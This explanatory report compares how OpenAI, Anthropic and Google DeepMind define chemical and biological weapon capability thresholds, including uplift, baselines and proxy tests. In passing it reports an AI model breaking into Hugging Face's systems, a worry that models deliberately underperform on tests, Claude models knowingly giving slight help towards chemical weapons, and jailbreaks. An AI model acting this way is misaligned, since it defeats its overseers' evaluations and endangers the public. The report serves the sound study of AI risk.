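# Chemical and biological capability thresholds for frontier AI models, and the comparison with offensive cyber

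## What a capability threshold is and what uplift means

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer commits to putting stronger protections around a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most advanced models, each publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities to the protections they require. These abilities include helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon and helping someone break into computer systems. The companies are concerned with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

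Each threshold works as a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a model with capability X requires mitigations Y, and the developer delays release or further development until they are in place. In the essay's main example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious non-expert so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The mitigations must prevent users from getting such advice out of the product, even when they try hard, and prevent terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Theft matters because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

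A test has to establish whether the "if" condition is met, since nobody can tell whether a model has the ability just by looking at it. A framework can therefore fail because the description of the ability is too vague to apply, the test misses the ability, or the protections let some misuse through.

The scheme took shape in 2023 at the nonprofit METR, then named ARC Evals, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design. Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which also credits Christiano and ARC Evals, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (2024) released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Sixteen companies then announced that they would have similar frameworks ready by a 2025 summit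 in France. According to Anthropic (2026), laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice have started to require developers to publish such frameworks.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect dangerous abilities soon can expect the protections just as soon, while those who think the abilities are decades away can expect to pay for little beyond the testing until then. But this works only if the tests detect the ability without constantly raising false alarms, and METR warned at the outset that developers might not manage to build such tests.

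METR also foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while careless competitors pressed on. Anthropic has since changed its policy for this reason. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally commit the company to following those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The "then" part of the formula is therefore a weaker commitment than it was.

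### Capability, safeguards and remaining risk

Capability is what a model can do for someone who has its full cooperation. Safeguards are the measures that keep a malicious person from getting that cooperation, including trained refusals, filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of accounts, and security around the weights. Remaining risk is the danger left once the safeguards are working. It depends on the model, its safeguards, and facts about the world, such as how many people try to cause harm and what other tools they have.

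A chatbot that declines every question about dangerous pathogens may still have all the relevant knowledge. Refusal is a safeguard, and users sometimes get around it with jailbreaks, which are patterns of prompts that lead a model to break its own rules. To measure the capability itself, developers often use a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals and giving it the best available tools and settings, so that the result approximates what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to elicit the capability.

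Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the distinction step by step. The company assesses the model's "inherent" risk without mitigations, applies mitigations, assesses the remaining risk, and then decides whether to accept it. A developer can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the higher of its two cyber thresholds, with strengthened protections against harmful use.

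There is some dispute about how to count the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, one more release probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company followed it, the industry could end up in a situation that none of them would have chosen. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this concern by committing the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

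### Uplift

The ability that matters for weapons is the ability to help a person, and a person can already get help from textbooks, search engines and colleagues. The usual measure is therefore uplift, meaning how much more likely someone is to succeed with the model than with the baseline tools alone:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with baseline tools)

P stands for probability, and the person in the first case has the baseline tools as well as the model. Dividing the first probability by the second instead gives a ratio, as in the statement that a model makes success "twice as likely".

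The Carnegie Endowment describes an experiment that would measure uplift directly. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and public sources of information, and ask them to produce and release a particular weapon. Only some of them would also have the AI model. Nobody can run this experiment, most obviously because it involves making and releasing a weapon. It is still useful as a standard because it would test both whether people with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they do better than people without it.

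Both questions are necessary because a ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the change. One model might raise someone's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million, and another might raise it from 20% to 60%. Both triple the chance, but the uplift is two in a million in the first case and 40 percentage points in the second. If a thousand people tried, the first model would add 0.002 successes on average and the second would add 400.

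The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which is likely when the task is hard and the group is small. And if people already succeed half the time, even a perfect model cannot raise the ratio above two. The difference can also mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 percentage points, but it could matter a great deal if success means a pandemic and many people are trying. Judging a claim about uplift requires both probabilities, and some idea of how many people would try and how bad the outcome would be.

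Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Suppose a person succeeds 10% of the time with the tools of a few years ago, 25% with last year's AI model and 30% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the old tools but only 5 over its predecessor. If the baseline moved forward every year, the total increase could become large without any single model looking dangerous. The companies mostly use fixed baselines from the past. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for one of its thresholds, against the best AI models of 2023.

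### A project with five stages

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a model may help with some of them and not others. In an invented example, a project has five stages that must all succeed, and a person has a 50% chance at each. Their chance of completing the project is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The table shows how different kinds of help would change these figures.

| Chance of success at each stage | Whole project | Uplift | Ratio |
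|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at all five (baseline) | 3.1% | – | – |
| 90% at one stage, 50% at the other four | 5.6% | 2.5 points | 1.8 |
| 100% at one stage, 50% at the other four | 6.3% | 3.1 points | 2.0 |
| 60% at all five | 7.8% | 4.7 points | 2.5 |

A model that raises the chance of success at one stage from 50% to nearly 100% looks impressive in a test of that stage, but the whole project still fails more than 90% of the time. Modest help at every stage increases the overall chance of success more. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that a "substantial chance" could mean a success rate above 10%, which none of these cases reaches.

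Help with a single stage can still make a large difference. If four stages are easy, with a 90% chance of success each, and one is very hard, with a 5% chance, the whole project again succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising the hard stage to 90% increases the total to 59%, while making one of the easy stages certain increases it only from 3.3% to 3.6%. So we can learn little about the whole project from a result for one stage, even a striking one, without knowing how hard the other stages are.

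The arithmetic assumes that the stages are independent, but they probably aren't, since someone who is good at one kind of laboratory work tends to be good at others. In the extreme case, half of all people would succeed at every stage and the other half at none. Each stage would still have a 50% success rate, but the whole project would succeed 50% of the time instead of 3%. The example also allows only one attempt per stage. With two independent attempts at each, the chance of success rises to 75% per stage and about 24% for the whole project. Multiplying stage results can therefore badly understate the danger, and a trial that follows the same people through the entire task is more useful than separate trials of its parts.

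### Novices, experts and the tests that stand in for danger

Uplift depends as much on the person receiving the help as on the model. A novice has basic technical training but no expertise in the weapon, roughly the level of an undergraduate science degree, though each framework defines the term differently. The Carnegie Endowment's hypothetical novice has perhaps $50,000 and six months. An expert has advanced training, which Google DeepMind's first framework defined as a PhD or above. The frameworks generally address the risk of novices making known weapons, because novices far outnumber experts, and of experts making new weapons, for which defences such as vaccines may not exist.

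The two groups differ largely in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A baker, for example, can tell by touch when dough is ready, which is hard to learn from a recipe. If laboratory work depends heavily on such skill, a model with textbook knowledge may help a novice much less than its test scores suggest. A model that can diagnose a failed attempt from a photograph might close some of the gap. The Carnegie Endowment proposes testing for this by having human experts advise beginners, recording where the advice helps most, and then checking whether a model can give similar advice.

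That is a proxy test, a safe task whose score stands in for a dangerous ability that nobody can test directly. Proxy tests range from laboratory work on harmless organisms, which is slow and expensive, to sets of questions that a computer can mark in minutes. OpenAI fixes indicative thresholds in advance for its automated tests. If a model scores above one, the company treats the capability as possibly present, and its advisers can ask for slower studies. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the actual capability threshold to leave a margin before the next round of testing.

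The quick tests are mostly easier than the real task, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that can't answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons, so a low score is reassuring if the testers made a serious effort to get the best out of the model. A model with a high score may have memorised similar questions, and even real knowledge may not be enough to help a novice complete the practical work. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not think they make a strong case that the risk is high.

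Offensive cyber is different because researchers can test the dangerous act directly. An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to do something the system should not allow, such as giving a stranger control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have no repair ready when an attacker finds it. Researchers can give a model real software on an isolated computer, ask it to find a flaw and write an exploit, and run the result. If the exploit works, the model has performed the dangerous act itself, so the test needs no novice or proxy.

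## How developers word the chemical and biological thresholds

There is no direct test for chemical and biological weapons, so much depends on how a developer describes the ability it is worried about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe it as help given to a dangerous person, but they differ on who that person is, which weapons count and what they compare the help with. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, even if all three agreed about what the model can do.

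### The current wording

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI expects that models at this level could make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

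In general, OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase an existing kind of risk and Critical for those that create a new kind with no ready precedent. In chemistry and biology, a model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new addition to the biological agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous. OpenAI thinks that spreading the ability to create such threats could cause millions of deaths. A model also reaches Critical if it could make a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish, using connected tools and equipment, with no human involved.

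This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has announced that it will change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the need for a broader approach. The immediate causes involved cybersecurity rather than biology. One OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another appeared to be close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework. In November, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the testing and safeguards for its newest models, still divided the biological tests into those for High and those for Critical. A separate framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May covers new legal duties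 and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Anthropic also has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

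Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. To reach it, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to go from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In the footnotes' examples, the team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

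Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold for severe harm, and a lower "tracked" level, which it added in April 2026. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the critical level, named CBRN uplift level 1, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in certain reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". At the tracked level, the uplift creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind measures uplift for both levels against a baseline without generative AI.

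| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | How much help | Kind of weapon | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create the threat | Known biological or chemical | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None in the threshold itself | Enables the expert, or does all the work | Highly dangerous new threats; if the model works alone, regulated or new biological agents | Possibly millions of deaths |
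| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | None | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Known chemical or biological | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | New chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
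| Google DeepMind tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Uplift that creates a "material" risk of attacks | CBRN | Significant but not severe |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Uplift that adds to expected harm | CBRN | Severe |

### What the differences mean in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the less capable attacker by education, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. The two descriptions overlap, since most people with little training also have little money, but a trained microbiologist working alone on a small budget fits only Google DeepMind's. If a model helped that person make a known weapon, that help would count towards Google DeepMind's threshold but not, on a literal reading, towards OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1. It wouldn't count towards OpenAI's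 Critical or Anthropic's CB-2 either, because the weapon isn't new.

OpenAI and Anthropic define a novice slightly differently. OpenAI requires a *relevant* technical background, while Anthropic gives the example of someone with any science or engineering degree, which would include a computer scientist who has never worked in a laboratory. A model that is useful only to people with laboratory experience might therefore enable OpenAI's novice but not Anthropic's.

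The thresholds also differ in how far the novice has to get. OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also covers deploying it, which is another stage at which the project can fail. A model that helped with production but with nothing afterwards could meet the High definition without clearly meeting CB-1. In practice the gap is probably smaller, because OpenAI's tests cover the whole process from idea to release. The tests therefore cover more than the threshold does, and OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give results about release, which the definition doesn't mention.

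The thresholds for the most serious abilities differ more obviously. Suppose a model could operate an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help. That would meet OpenAI's threshold for Critical, the top level of its scale. It would not meet the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. It would presumably meet the lower one, CB-1, because a novice could simply ask the model to do the work.

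The harm is hard to compare because the companies describe it so differently. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed a few thousand people might not destabilise global systems. If Anthropic applied its definition strictly, CB-1 would cover fewer weapons than OpenAI's High threshold does, and probably very few chemical ones.

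### Why the baseline matters

The three baselines that the companies state all exclude the current generation of AI, but they differ in what else they exclude. OpenAI's baseline holds everything at its 2021 level, including search engines, published research and laboratory supplies. Google DeepMind's baseline removes only generative AI, so it improves whenever other tools do.

Suppose a journal published a clear guide to a difficult laboratory technique in 2024, and a new model can explain the technique just as well. By OpenAI's measure, all of the model's help is uplift, because the baseline is a novice with the tools of 2021, who doesn't have the guide. By Google DeepMind's measure, the model adds almost nothing, because the baseline is a novice in a world without generative AI, who could still read the guide.

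OpenAI's baseline also includes some generative AI, since the company's GPT-3 was available in 2021, though it was far weaker than later models. Anthropic's example of a baseline for CB-2 includes the much stronger GPT-4, released in 2023, so a new model has to add more to show the same uplift.

The choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In an invented example, a developer sets the threshold at an uplift of 20 percentage points, and people using its new model succeed 28% of the time.

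| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Uplift from the new model | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 24 points | Yes |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 7% | 21 points | Yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 12% | 16 points | No |
| Last year's best AI model | 24% | 4 points | No |

The people, the task and the new model are the same in every row. The example simplifies the real frameworks, since Anthropic's 2023 baseline applies to expert-backed teams, not novices. But it shows why saying that a model provides "little uplift" is almost useless without naming the baseline, which could be a library or a rival chatbot.

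If the baseline is fixed, rather than moving as in the last row, every later model of similar strength passes the threshold once AI in general has passed it. In the example, a model that gave people a 25% chance of success would pass because it was 21 points above the tools of 2021, even though it was only one point better than a model anyone could already use. The threshold would no longer separate releases that change the danger from those that don't.

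Both comparisons are useful. The fixed one measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, and the moving one measures how much a particular release would change it. The fixed baseline seems better for a capability threshold because it captures danger that grows gradually. A developer can still consider other models when it decides how much protection to require. Google DeepMind treats them as one of several considerations. OpenAI sets stricter conditions. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but it must do so publicly, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

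Anthropic states no baseline for CB-1, although much depends on it. Taken literally, a good textbook can "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background, and so could many older models. Anthropic does include a comparison in its recommendation for models that cross the threshold. It calls on developers to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly *more likely* to cause catastrophic harm by using a model or stealing its weights. This most naturally means more likely than if the developer had not released the model, a baseline that changes as other models become available. So a company could use one comparison to decide that a model has the ability and another to decide that releasing it is safe.

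OpenAI's Critical threshold has no baseline of its own either, but this matters less because OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. Also, whether a model can complete the whole process without a human doesn't depend on what people could do before.

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

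Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for both models and the protections around them. In October 2024 the company began using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and kept safety levels for the protections.

Anthropic's 2025 weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One threshold, CBRN-3, was paired with a set of protections called ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic said its concern at this level was that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. In March, it had added a higher threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs".

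Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the two thresholds differ in whether the weapon is new. CB-1, the lower threshold, still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic removed states from the definition of the higher threshold and explains in a footnote that it has in mind the sorts of teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble.

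In May 2026 Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold again, "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. The company published a marked-up copy of the changes but gave no other reason for them in its changelog. When it revised its threshold for automated AI research in July, it devoted a paragraph to the problem it was trying to solve and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The novel-weapons change deserved at least as much explanation, because it altered the definition of a weapon that could rival COVID-19.

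The present wording has an advantage over the March 2025 phrase "substantially uplift", which leaves open how much uplift is substantial. CB-2 instead depends on whether a particular kind of team would still need to recruit a particular kind of specialist. People who have done comparable work can give an informed opinion on this, for instance by judging whether a model's advice is as good as their own.

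The CB-2 definition relies on Anthropic's belief that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If materials, equipment or bad luck in the laboratory stop most projects, a model could replace the specialist without bringing the team much closer to a weapon. A model might also help a team that already had a specialist work several times faster. A strict reading of CB-2 would not cover this increase in danger, because the model wouldn't be substituting for anyone.

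### Is the wording too vague?

All three companies word their thresholds with terms of degree instead of numbers. OpenAI uses "meaningful", Anthropic "significantly" and Google DeepMind "material". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a biological or chemical threat, or 100% of them. These readings differ by a factor of 10,000.

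Google DeepMind's threshold has a less obvious ambiguity, because "severe scale" could refer either to the attack or to the model's addition to expected harm (the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do). If a model raises the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point, it adds 100 expected deaths. The model has probably crossed the threshold if "severe scale" refers to the attack, but 100 deaths may well be too few if it refers to the addition.

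The companies acknowledge that test results alone don't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI combines them with "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic concedes that two developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like. Each company makes this judgment about its own product, under commercial pressure, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right.

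OpenAI determined that its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the system card, doubts that they deserve the Critical designation but is not confident. The uncertainty is partly because Mowshowitz worries that the models may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. Even with perfect tests, a reader would still have to decide what it means to "enable" an expert.

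Developers reply that nobody can specify the right tests in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed evaluations with a general requirement to make the case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or raise the alarm long before there is any real danger, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

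Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports this. The policy included a sixfold safety buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous level, but the company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and it concluded that existing techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The policy also required testing every three months. Anthropic once missed that deadline by three days to get better results, and it later concluded that the schedule had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered stronger evidence, then found that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. These lapses don't seem serious, but they show that precise rules can force a company to choose between following the rule and running the better test.

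These are good reasons not to fix the tests, but the objection to "meaningful" is about the ability the tests are meant to detect. A company could define High as enabling one novice in ten, or one in a thousand, and still change its tests whenever it liked. The Carnegie Endowment has suggested a definition of this kind, a success rate above 10%. Developers could answer that such a figure would be falsely precise, because nobody can run the experiment that would measure it. But it would let two experts who disagreed about a model know whether they were disagreeing about the evidence or about the meaning of a word. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is more definite without committing the company to a test. Anthropic gives rough figures for the team's budget and the number of specialists, and a historical event as the measure of harm, though it presents them only as examples.

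Anthropic would prefer that independent bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. This would remove the conflict of interest but leave the wording vague, so the independent bodies would soon need their own view of what "significantly" means.

How much vague wording matters depends partly on whether the developer can correct a mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least when users reach the model through the developer's own service. The argument is that small-scale misuse will probably come first, people will notice it, and the developer can then withdraw the model. If so, setting a threshold somewhat too high would not be a disaster.

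OpenAI selects its categories on nearly the opposite assumption. Using criteria partly informed by a similar framework from Meta, it tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The commentary's argument is plausible for many chemical attacks, which don't spread from person to person, but much weaker for a contagious agent. Withdrawing the model would not stop an outbreak that had already started, and people who fail to make a pathogen have strong reasons to hide the attempt, so the developer may have no smaller incident to notice first.

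## Why biology gets more of the testing than chemistry

Contagion also helps to explain why most of the published tests concern biology, even though developers' thresholds name chemical and biological weapons together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), biological threats are potentially more severe, so OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. The card lists ten tests, two of which OpenAI is retiring. They cover subjects such as virology, laboratory procedures and protein design, and none is about chemical weapons. OpenAI also relies on earlier laboratory studies, outside testing and red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. It placed GPT-6 Astra at High for biology and chemistry together.

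In February 2026, Anthropic published a table of evidence on its models' "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" in which all five rows were about biology. Its chemical evidence comes mostly from small groups of experts. Anthropic asked two specialists in defence against chemical weapons to probe Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, and reported briefly that their findings mirrored those of the biologists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a trial with ten chemists. But every automated test of weapons capabilities for that model and for Mythos 5.1, its September successor, was still about biology.

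Tests of safeguards also focus more on biology than chemistry. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. Anthropic pays hackers up to $45,000 for a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, but as of February it judged their attempts on eight biological questions. Those questions could easily miss a weakness in chemistry. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that two Claude models, when operating a computer, had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The safeguards failed, but we can't tell from this whether the help was useful.

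### Why a biological attack could be worse

A contagious agent multiplies in the people it infects. If each person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission, even if the attacker released only a small amount. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so the amount an attacker can make and spread limits the harm. Anthropic argues that a chemical campaign would probably need many smaller attacks to become catastrophic, which would give the authorities chances to detect it before then.

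A pandemic can kill far more people than a chemical attack. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, while the best-known chemical attack by a terrorist group, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 14 people. Using the lower estimate, a model that raised the chance of another pandemic of that size by one in a million would add seven expected deaths. To add as many through another attack like Tokyo's, it would have to raise the chance of one by 50 percentage points. A chemical attack could be much worse than Tokyo's, but even for one that killed a thousand people, the increase would have to be 0.7 percentage points, which is 7,000 times as large as for the pandemic.

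The argument for testing biology more than chemistry rests on contagion, and some biological weapons aren't contagious. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the amount of material limits an anthrax attack much as it limits a chemical one. Accordingly, Anthropic says its first priority within biology is threats with pandemic potential.

Controls on materials also differ. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts certain toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them into three lists with different controls. Member states must declare relevant activities and pass national laws that bind people and companies, and an international organisation sends inspectors. The treaty banning biological weapons has no comparable inspectorate, although many countries have their own rules on dangerous pathogens.

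Advice from a chatbot doesn't by itself get anyone a controlled material, so these controls should reduce the uplift from knowledge alone, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, which it thinks depend more on access to materials. But it groups chemical weapons with biological ones, as weapons that knowledge could help people develop much faster.

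### What attackers have done so far

Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and have killed relatively few people with them. Some of the best-known cases are below, with death counts that include people who died of their injuries years later.

| Year | Attacker | Kind of weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Followers of the guru Rajneesh, in Oregon | Biological | 751 people ill, no deaths |
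| 1993 | Aum Shinrikyo, in Tokyo | Biological | No known casualties |
| 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo, in Matsumoto | Chemical | 8 deaths |
| 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo, in Tokyo | Chemical | 14 deaths, thousands sought treatment |
| 2001 | Sender of the US anthrax letters | Biological | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the most informative case because it tried both chemical and biological attacks. It had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed while its chemical attacks killed people. Chemistry was apparently easier for this group, though one organisation in the 1990s is limited evidence for a general rule. The anthrax letters fit this pattern because the FBI concluded that the sender was already an expert, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. The Islamic State later used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, where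 controlling territory gave it an advantage.

This record is a poor guide to the worst case, because no terrorist group has caused a pandemic. It is more useful as evidence of which weapons people manage to make, and in that respect it gives some reason to worry about chemistry, even though the possible death toll is much smaller than for biology.

### Does a low biological score mean low chemical risk?

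The severity of biological threats is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't affect whether a biological test measures chemical ability. OpenAI's shortcut of using biological tests to judge chemical ability works only if the two abilities are correlated.

Relying on biological tests causes little trouble when a model scores high, because OpenAI then treats it as High in chemistry as well, but a model that scores low might stay below the High threshold without taking a single chemical test. This matters more for smaller models than for OpenAI's largest, which are already at High. It also matters for the Critical threshold, because OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical after it fell short on all four current tests for that level, which are all biological.

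There is some justification for using biology results to judge a model's chemical capability. Models that improve at one science usually improve at others. Searching the literature, planning a long project and working out why an experiment failed are useful for developing both chemical and biological weapons. Chemists and biologists who examined Mythos Preview also reported similar findings, which supports the approach.

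Later results were more mixed. Chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5 at or near specialist level, higher than the biologists' median rating. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

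The median chemistry rating is 3, higher than for biology, but the mean is 2. With three raters, whether chemistry looks more dangerous depends on which average is used. Different people rated the two subjects, so the gap may also partly reflect how generous they were. These results make it hard to assume that models always rate higher on biology, but they don't establish that the models are better at chemistry. Amazon has also found that results differ by weapon type.

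The trial of Mythos 5 is more informative about how a model helps. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Each worked alone on a problem involving a new chemical agent, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, with overall uplift clustered around "moderate". The plans looked plausible on paper, but the model couldn't overcome some practical obstacles.

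The chemistry testers also found errors in arithmetic and molecular notation. The model presented invented numbers as confidently as numbers it had found in a source, so users had to recalculate them to tell the difference. People with more expertise generally got more help from the model, which limits what we can learn about CB-1 from the trial. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts, presumably because they didn't specialise in weapons, but a chemist with a PhD is much more likely to catch a mistake than the novice described in CB-1.

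Biological tests could miss a chemical risk even if ability in the two subjects rose at exactly the same rate. Suppose a model needs a score of 40 to give a novice meaningful help with a chemical weapon, and 60 to do the same with a biological one. A model that scores 50 in both subjects is below the biological threshold but above the chemical one. Aum's experience suggests that the chemical threshold might be the lower one, as in this example, but controls on materials might make it the higher one. Biological tests can't show which is true. The two scores could also stop rising together if a developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, which would lower the biological score but leave most of the model's chemical ability intact.

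A low score on biology tests is therefore reassuring about chemistry mainly when the model is weak at science in general, since a model that is weak only in biology may still be capable in chemistry.

Some researchers reason in the opposite direction, from chemistry to biology. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive to challenge the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge prevents people from making biological weapons. The case seems to be better evidence about chemistry. If a lone attacker can learn demanding chemical skills, tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier in chemistry than the biological tests assume, whether or not the same is true of growing a virus.

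### What a chemical threshold would need

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold for chemical weapons alone. To write one, a developer would first have to choose a level of harm. For legal compliance, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk more broadly than in its main policy, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, and explicitly includes expert-level help with chemical weapons. A chemical threshold at about this level would cover attacks that a strict reading of CB-1 leaves out.

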